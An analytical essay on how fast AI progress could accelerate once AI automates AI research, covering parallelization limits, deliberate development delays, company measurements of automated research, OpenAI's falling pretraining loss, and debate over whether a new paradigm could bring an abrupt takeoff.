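If new models arrive slowly, a company could try to compensate by running more copies of the current one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this has a limit, which the standard growth equation leaves out.

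Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Adding engineers cannot remove the waiting between these steps, but better tools can, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. He assumes that useful research effort equals the research labour available or the amount that can be used with existing tools, whichever is smaller.

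In AI research, both experiments and teamwork limit that amount. Some of the calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run requires faster chips or better methods. Teamwork is harder when the researchers are copies with the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

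The outcome after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growth of the workforce, the outcome still depends on the usual condition on r. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing growth to accelerate.

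In Trammell's model, self-sustaining acceleration still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, since copies can share code, records and context immediately. Such an improvement fits a large initial jump better than a long acceleration.

Hardly anyone has measured how many AI agents can work on a task before extra agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The results would show where that limit lies and whether better coordination tools change it.

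### What a six-week delay postpones

In November 2026 Anthropic deliberately lengthened one round of its development by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

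The AI Futures Project estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later as a result, though Lifland (2026) thinks the model slightly understates the delay (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so small because Anthropic continued its research. Its existing models and staff can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and the new model can use whatever they find. The company loses only the help that the new model would have given during the delay. If, for example, that help would have made research 5 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two days. The loss would be larger if each new model sped up research much more than the one before.

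A repeated delay has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. In Ord's terms, this rule sets a minimum generation time for improvements that depend on a new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months for the first milestone and about three and a half to five months for the second.

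In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They say the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Restricting research itself has a much larger estimated effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

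## What has been measured inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does. Such figures can describe four different things: the share of code AI writes, the share of research work it does, how much it speeds up research, and how much faster AI improves as a result. AI can write 90 per cent of the code while hardly speeding up AI progress.

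Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days: 25 writing code, 25 choosing and interpreting experiments, and 50 waiting for the experiments to run. An AI then starts writing 90 per cent of the code. The time people spend on coding falls from 25 days to 5, because they still write some of it and have to describe and review the rest. The AI has therefore taken over only 40 per cent of the team's working time (20 days out of 50). The project now takes 80 days, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If software supplies half of AI progress and additional chips the other half, AI as a whole improves only about 12 per cent faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 75 days.

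### Code and research work at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on its own. Anthropic counts lines that reach its production software and can be traced to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have given figures of 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

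The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, since it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

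Marina Favaro and P. Wright of Anthropic published a measure closer to research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper estimates that Claude, with only high-level human supervision, led about 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development early in the year and 26 per cent in August, the figures that Chan and colleagues report. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by similar models. But the 26 per cent excludes AI's contribution to the other 74 per cent, which people led.

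If AI-led work, which grew from 1 to 26 per cent of the total, took no human time and replaced work that people would otherwise have done, the same staff could do only about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). This gain applies only to labour, and Anthropic's researchers still have to wait for experiments and for one another. The company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

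### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

By mid-August, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the human staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much labour the company gets from its agents but not how useful that labour is, since an agent can work all night on a problem that a good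 researcher would have dropped after an hour.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly since 2025. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

The company also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the total. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

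OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time (the Baumol effect within a single company).

### Tests of AI as a researcher

The most widely used measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, three doublings in a year.

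METR's test is running out of difficult tasks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. This makes it harder to tell whether the horizon is growing faster, at a time when AI systems are starting to do a substantial part of AI research.

Other tests use research tasks directly. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show that models have become very good at improving something when a computer can measure the improvement. They do not mean that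 Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

Claude-based agents have also carried out a whole research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of that gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. If automated researchers' results often have this transfer problem, Anthropic would still need large experiments to find out which ones are useful.

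Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the human choice. It rated the best model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude has therefore become better at avoiding some human mistakes, but the test does not show that it has better research judgement than the people it works with.

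Academic tests cover other parts of the process. PostTrainBench, published by Rank and colleagues in 2026, tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum in 15 months. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

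Ordinary work can also be more demanding than a benchmark. In November 2026, according to its *Our latest work* page, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How much faster research and AI progress have become

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because developers have overestimated such gains before. In a METR survey of technical workers cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

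Companies have relied on employee surveys for important decisions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

A fourfold rise in researchers' output does not make AI progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its researchers about ten times as much as it did to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

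The disagreement is largely about how heavily research depends on compute. If software and chips each account for half of AI progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. In the production function with an elasticity of 1, this takes nine times as much labour if labour and compute have equal weight, and 27 times as much if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Five times as much labour is enough only if labour has a weight of at least about two-thirds. A fourfold rise in workers' output would make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast if compute has a weight of one-half, and about 1.3 times as fast if it has a weight of two-thirds.

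Anthropic's assessment in August was consistent with that range. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. This suggests a larger effect, but METR was guessing when it attributed most of the increase to AI.

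The pace of AI progress can also change for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and of models that reason at length before answering. People found this better way to train models, as AI systems were not yet doing much research in 2024.

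A more recent acceleration is hard to measure because it covers so few models. Anthropic fitted trend lines to its models' scores on the same kind of index. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the second figure depends on a jump of about eight points between two models released two months apart. The lower figure is safer to use, but neither shows what caused the change.

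### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the available measurements for a rough test of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

For the returns to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year:

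ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Most historical estimates of r are somewhat higher. For the third factor they use Epoch AI's index and find that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of its training compute rises by 1. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling training efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than:

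1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Almost no evidence exists on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the change since February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out that month, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI help had multiplied research output by four in the meantime, as Anthropic's employees reported, the average gain per point would be:

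ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

The 9 per cent gain gives a product of about 0.56, a little over half the threshold for the loop. AI help would have had to multiply output by about 12 over those 16 points to reach that threshold.

Nine per cent is probably too high as an average. Employees may have overestimated their gain, and a company's research effort grows more slowly than its researchers' output because it also depends on compute. The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's score with a survey about Mythos Preview, a different model.

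However, the gain per point has been rising, which the average does not show. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that cannot write working code contributes almost nothing to research, even if it scores much higher than its predecessor. Once models can complete whole tasks, the same improvement in score lets them take over a meaningful amount of work. Chan and colleagues also think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

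The rate of efficiency improvement is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of development, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1. The table shows how much the result changes.

| Growth in efficiency | Gain in research output since February 2025 | Gain per point | Product of the three factors |
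|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 3-fold a year | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold a year | 2-fold | 4% | 0.59 |
| 10-fold a year | 4-fold | 9% | 1.18 |

The older trend in capability provides a rough check on the estimates of efficiency growth. Training compute has grown between four- and fivefold a year. By the 6.5-point rule, that growth combined with a yearly tripling of efficiency would add about 17 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic measured before the recent acceleration. With a tenfold gain in efficiency instead, the total would have been about 25 points. The lower estimate therefore fits the years up to 2025 better, which supports the conclusion that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. That estimate is a weaker guide to late 2026, after both the trend in capability and the use of AI in research had changed.

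### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released the clearest evidence so far that AI progress had sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average prediction error that appears in scaling laws (lower is better). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the methods applied later mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

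The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The newest models are below 0.8, and OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation that pretraining still brought gains.

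METR then fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws make this more striking. If effective training compute grows at a constant rate g, the formula for prediction error gives:

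dL/dt = −α(L − E)g

As the loss L approaches its floor E, the same growth in effective compute reduces the loss by less each year. If the formula still holds, a sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore means that the logarithm of effective compute grew more than seven times as fast as before. The faster growth could have come from more chips, better software or both.

However, the period before 2026 is an unusually weak baseline. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. At the slow rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. So the loss must have fallen very little for much of the time after GPT-4, and part of the acceleration since February 2026 is a recovery from that slow period.

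In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation for the change in trend that does not require much help from AI. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, just when the trend changed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as the result of two years of research. On this account, two years of mostly human discoveries reached the models at once, and OpenAI then trained larger models with chips it had already acquired. gw does not claim this is definitely true but thinks it should be the default explanation.

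The timing supports gw's account of how the acceleration began. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time did not overtake human working time until June, when the research behind Spud was already finished. AI help is a more plausible cause of the later improvements, since agents were supplying three times as many workdays as people by August. Even so, Pachocki treats a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as a future possibility, conceivable as soon as 2027.

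Compute probably made a large contribution. OpenAI's stock of chips had grown about 17-fold in the two years before Spud, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the company had plenty of room for larger training runs. OpenAI also halted its video generator, Sora, to free up compute for Spud, according to gentic.news. If Brockman's description is accurate, software must have helped too. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. The loss alone isn't enough to work out how much each contributed, because it would fall by the same amount whether a company used ten times as many chips or made its training ten times as efficient.

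According to gentic.news, Spud had "a new architecture and data mix", but this is weak evidence of a new architecture. The term could mean a change as large as the Transformer was in 2017, or only a different arrangement of layers. In either case, the models in OpenAI's data are still large networks that learn by predicting text, which is why OpenAI can compare them all on one scale. The fall in loss is therefore evidence that progress can speed up sharply without a paradigm change, whatever role AI played in it.

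Prediction error on one company's code is also a narrow measure. Adding more code to the training data would reduce this error without an equal gain on other kinds of text. The measure also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

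### What companies would need to publish

Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to discoveries. Company records already contain most of the data that would answer these questions. The table lists the main items, including the training compute that would help explain OpenAI's loss data.

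| Unknown | What a company could publish | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training efficiency | Training compute and loss for each model, with results for old and new methods at several scales | How much progress comes from software and how much from chips |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research | Whether efficiency grows faster than the effort behind it |
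| AI's contribution to research | Share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well AI does on real training problems | Whether AI produces discoveries or mainly code |
| Effect of a more capable model | Output of researchers randomly given either a newer or an older model | The gain in research effort per point of capability |
| Progress after pretraining | Compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training | Improvements that pretraining loss misses |

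The randomised comparison would be especially useful, because the calibration has no direct measurement of that factor. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, so they could give it to half of a research group first. They would need to measure completed research rather than lines of code, and run the trial long enough for experiments to finish.

Spending on inference for research is the easiest gap in the data to close. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for it. Without such figures, the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is hard to interpret. Growth from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have little effect on total research effort, while growth from 0.3 to 30 per cent would mean that AI labour had become one of the largest inputs to research.

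Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on all this, because existing rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. OpenAI also says that it and other developers should have to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Figures for training compute and efficiency would reveal still more. Companies could report these confidentially to governments and independent auditors, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and publish the less sensitive figures.

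## Whether gradual scaling still implies a slow takeoff

Scaling laws relate the performance of AI to effective compute. They contain no dates. How fast capability rises over time depends on two quantities multiplied together:

capability gained per year = (capability gained per tenfold increase in effective compute) × (tenfold increases per year)

A smooth scaling curve is evidence that the capability gained from each doubling of effective compute will not suddenly jump. A slow takeoff also requires effective compute to keep growing slowly, and automated research would speed up that growth.

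### The same curve at a different speed

Suppose capability rises by one step each time effective compute grows tenfold, and physical compute and software each supply half a step a year, so capability rises by one step a year. These numbers are close to those in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, in which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. On a logarithmic scale, chips and spending together supply 0.57 of a step a year and algorithms 0.48.

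If AI systems make software improve ten times as fast, software supplies five steps a year while compute still supplies half a step, so capability rises by 5.5 steps a year. The chart of capability against effective compute stays the same, but a step that used to take a year now takes about nine and a half weeks.

The example assumes that faster research would speed up all of software's half step a year. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations that help more as compute grows account for 88 per cent of past gains in training efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. On the reading least favourable to a fast takeoff, faster researchers could speed up only the other 12 per cent, or 0.06 of a step a year. With research ten times faster, capability would then advance about 1.5 steps a year if compute kept growing, and 0.6 if the stock of chips stayed fixed, which is slower than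 today.

That reading goes too far, because somebody had to invent the Transformer before extra compute could increase its advantage. Still, automated research could have very different effects in two worlds with the same smooth curve.

A smooth scaling curve can also be either steep or shallow. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves language models by about one standard deviation of human ability, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outperforms 84 per cent of people. He could imagine the gain per tenfold increase rising to between four and six standard deviations around human level, though he expected only about 1.2 when AI matches the best humans. In Go, he estimated that a strongly superhuman program is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled player. The table uses that gap as a stand-in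 for the human range in general.

| Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute | Time at one tenfold increase a year | Time at 5.5 tenfold increases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 5.5 years | 12 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 13 months | 2.4 months |

Neither faster software progress nor a steeper curve requires a new paradigm, and either alone would be enough to shorten a takeoff from more than five years to about one.

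### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, still ties the most abrupt takeoff to a new kind of AI. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence and that a more brain-like system eventually would. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm. Only about 25,000 genes specify the whole human body, yet the brain they produce took people from life on the savannah to farming, science and rockets without a change in design. Byrnes infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet.

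Byrnes guesses that researchers would need between 0 and 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results of such a system to superintelligence, in contrast to the millions he attributes to AI 2027. "Millions" may be too high. The scenario's takeoff forecast includes the equivalent of about 118 years of work by a company's human researchers, which would be roughly 350,000 person-years for a staff of 3,000. That is still more than ten thousand times Byrnes's upper figure.

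Byrnes's small figure follows from how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful long before they can work things out as people do. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, so it would have little to show until late in its development. By the time it could do something language models could not, it would have almost everything it needed to go much further. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It takes a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it well past that.

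He also expects training to need about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4 and take perhaps two weeks. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

Byrnes explains his difference from AI 2027 with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

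Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In AI 2027, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but automated research makes optimisation power rise even faster. In Byrnes's account, recalcitrance is low once someone has found the right algorithm, so human researchers could do the remaining work without a feedback loop. These are separate routes to a fast takeoff, and evidence against one does little to rule out the other.

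His upper limit of two years is longer than the nine months that AI 2027 allows between automated coding and superintelligence. A new paradigm adds the possibility of a takeoff lasting days or weeks, with almost no warning.

### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt answered that Christiano's argument about weaker versions applies to every paradigm. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody will have an early, inefficient version of the same method. A company could make that version work by running it on a huge cluster of chips, and Greenblatt expects it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the efficient version exists. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition even more gradual.

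A simple core can still take a long time to find. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, but researchers took many years to get from the first language models to today's.

Byrnes had challenged his critics to explain what could keep a half-finished system far from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, if it was already good enough to look promising. Greenblatt answers that an early system might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same things, and that closing this gap would take time. If training efficiency tripled every year, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years. At ten times that pace, it would take seven and a half months, so even in this case the length of takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up the research.

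Another commenter pointed out that evolution improves brains by small changes, each of which must have been useful when it appeared, so the brain's algorithm probably does something useful before all its components are in place. Byrnes replied that his starting point is a system that does impressive things language models cannot, and that a brain-like system with missing parts would not do those things either.

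This reply is somewhat persuasive, and becomes more so as language models improve, because a rival method then has to achieve more before anyone outside its field notices it. But it addresses when people would notice the method and doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about compute. Companies now own clusters thousands of times larger than Byrnes thinks the finished method would need, so they could run even a very inefficient version of it. Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years also isn't based on any measurement.

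Greenblatt forecast a takeoff of about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he gave about a 65 per cent chance that language models would be the main route to fully automated AI research, but only around 30 per cent that scaling them would produce superintelligence. He expects a takeoff of months to years whether or not language models scale that far, because he thinks compute drives progress in any paradigm and poor versions come before good ones.

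He put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at about 10 per cent before AI research is fully automated, and at 20 per cent at any point before extreme superintelligence. He gave about a 3 per cent chance to the classic scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He counted the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence against that scenario, because believers in gradual progress had predicted such investment and believers in a sudden breakthrough had not.

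### Byrnes in 2026

Byrnes has adjusted his view of language models but not of takeoff. By February 2026 he had stopped saying that the models would plateau, because they kept improving, and instead said that they would not gain some human abilities.

That month he also offered a new argument for a sudden takeoff, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, better learning algorithms have made training language models only about ten times as efficient since 2018. He reasons that if developers get close to the limit of a new method quickly, they would do the same with a brain-like one. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence. He adds that a system needing little data or compute would be much quicker to test and improve.

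As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that a plausible breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips and 8 from better data.

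The breakdown supports his conclusion less well than he thinks. Engineering and data are software too, and together with learning algorithms they account for a factor of 100. By his figures, developers were still finding large savings on the same task years after GPT-2. A brain-like system might need less data, but it would still need efficient code, and its developers would not have had seven years to improve that code.

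In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that even if half of all training compute went into reinforcement learning, that half might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information a model absorbs, because a long attempt at a task reveals little more than whether it succeeded. In the comments, he writes that people have a way of "figuring things out" that language models do not have, "not now and not ever". He presents this as an opinion he is not defending there, and refers readers to his 2025 essay for his views on takeoff.

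Recent results in mathematics make the opinion harder to hold in a strong form. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, an AI-constructed proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Byrnes argues, however, that mathematicians can follow results of this kind using concepts they already have, whereas humanity built whole fields of mathematics from nothing.

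The distinction may be real, but AI does not need to pass such a hard test to sustain the research loop. Experts could also understand a better training recipe or a more efficient network with existing concepts. Language models could therefore drive a software intelligence explosion for some time even if Byrnes is right about what they can never do.

### Capability and economic output

Whether AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff depends on what one measures. By capability, it clearly does.

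Christiano instead defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. In AI 2027, AI takes some jobs in late 2026, before superintelligence, and the stock market rises 30 per cent that year, according to *The AI Agent Report 2027*, a newsletter's summary of the scenario. But the scenario's chapter on "The AI Economy" is set in 2028, after superintelligence, and in Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI doesn't automate most of the economy until about 2029.

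These effects are far too small to double world output. If output grew by 3 per cent in each year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to grow by 83 per cent in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling before superintelligence arrived.

The scenario could still count as slow under Christiano's definition, because of how output grows afterwards. Suppose output grew by 3 per cent in 2026, 5 per cent in 2027, 25 per cent in 2028 and 50 per cent in 2029. It would have doubled over four years without yet doubling in a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though superintelligence had arrived two years earlier after a few months of automated research. If factories and robots multiplied faster and output doubled during 2028, the same takeoff would count as fast.

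Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, from bottlenecks to using AI in the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. A software feedback loop could overcome the first kind and leave the second in place.

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff matters less here than his prediction that weaker AI would transform the world before much stronger AI arrived. Continuous progress does not guarantee this. If AI advances 5.5 steps a year, a business that needs a year to adopt a new system will finish when the best AI is more than five steps ahead of that system. The weaker versions come first, as Christiano said, but they don't stay the best available for long enough to change much.

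### If automated researchers find the new paradigm

AI systems might discover the next paradigm themselves, so a takeoff could begin with language models and end with a different kind of AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, from evolutions of existing methods, such as continual learning and much longer working memory. They think some of these evolutions will be necessary for human-level AI, and that paradigm shifts are more likely once improvements to existing methods reach a ceiling. They expect work on both to continue in parallel, with progress in one speeding up the other, and think self-improving AI could design new architectures.

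Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, estimates how long a search might take without such help. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T is the number of years since the last comparable discovery, the chance of another within x years is:

P = x / (T + x)

The Transformer appeared nine years before the post, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within about five. Even someone who is sure that language models cannot reach human-level AI should therefore take seriously the chance of human-level AI around 2030.

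Lindy's law is a crude guide, because its estimate depends on which past discoveries count as comparable. Astral Codex Ten expects the wait to be shorter, since the number of researchers is growing and AI will add more. If AI made the search ten times as fast, the nine-year median would shrink to about eleven months. But nobody has shown that AI can speed up conceptual discoveries that much. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a very small part of what research agents at OpenAI did.

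A new paradigm would not necessarily bring a jump in capability. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies will keep scaling language models until that stops working, then try the alternatives they already have. On this view, the new paradigm will probably start where the old one stopped and advance at the same rate. The starting point is plausible, but the Transformer is a counterexample to the claim that progress would continue at the same rate, because its advantage over the older LSTM widened with scale. A successor could start at the same level and then improve faster. It could also do so sooner than the Transformer did. Developers took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT mostly because they had to scale up, and the data centres now exist.

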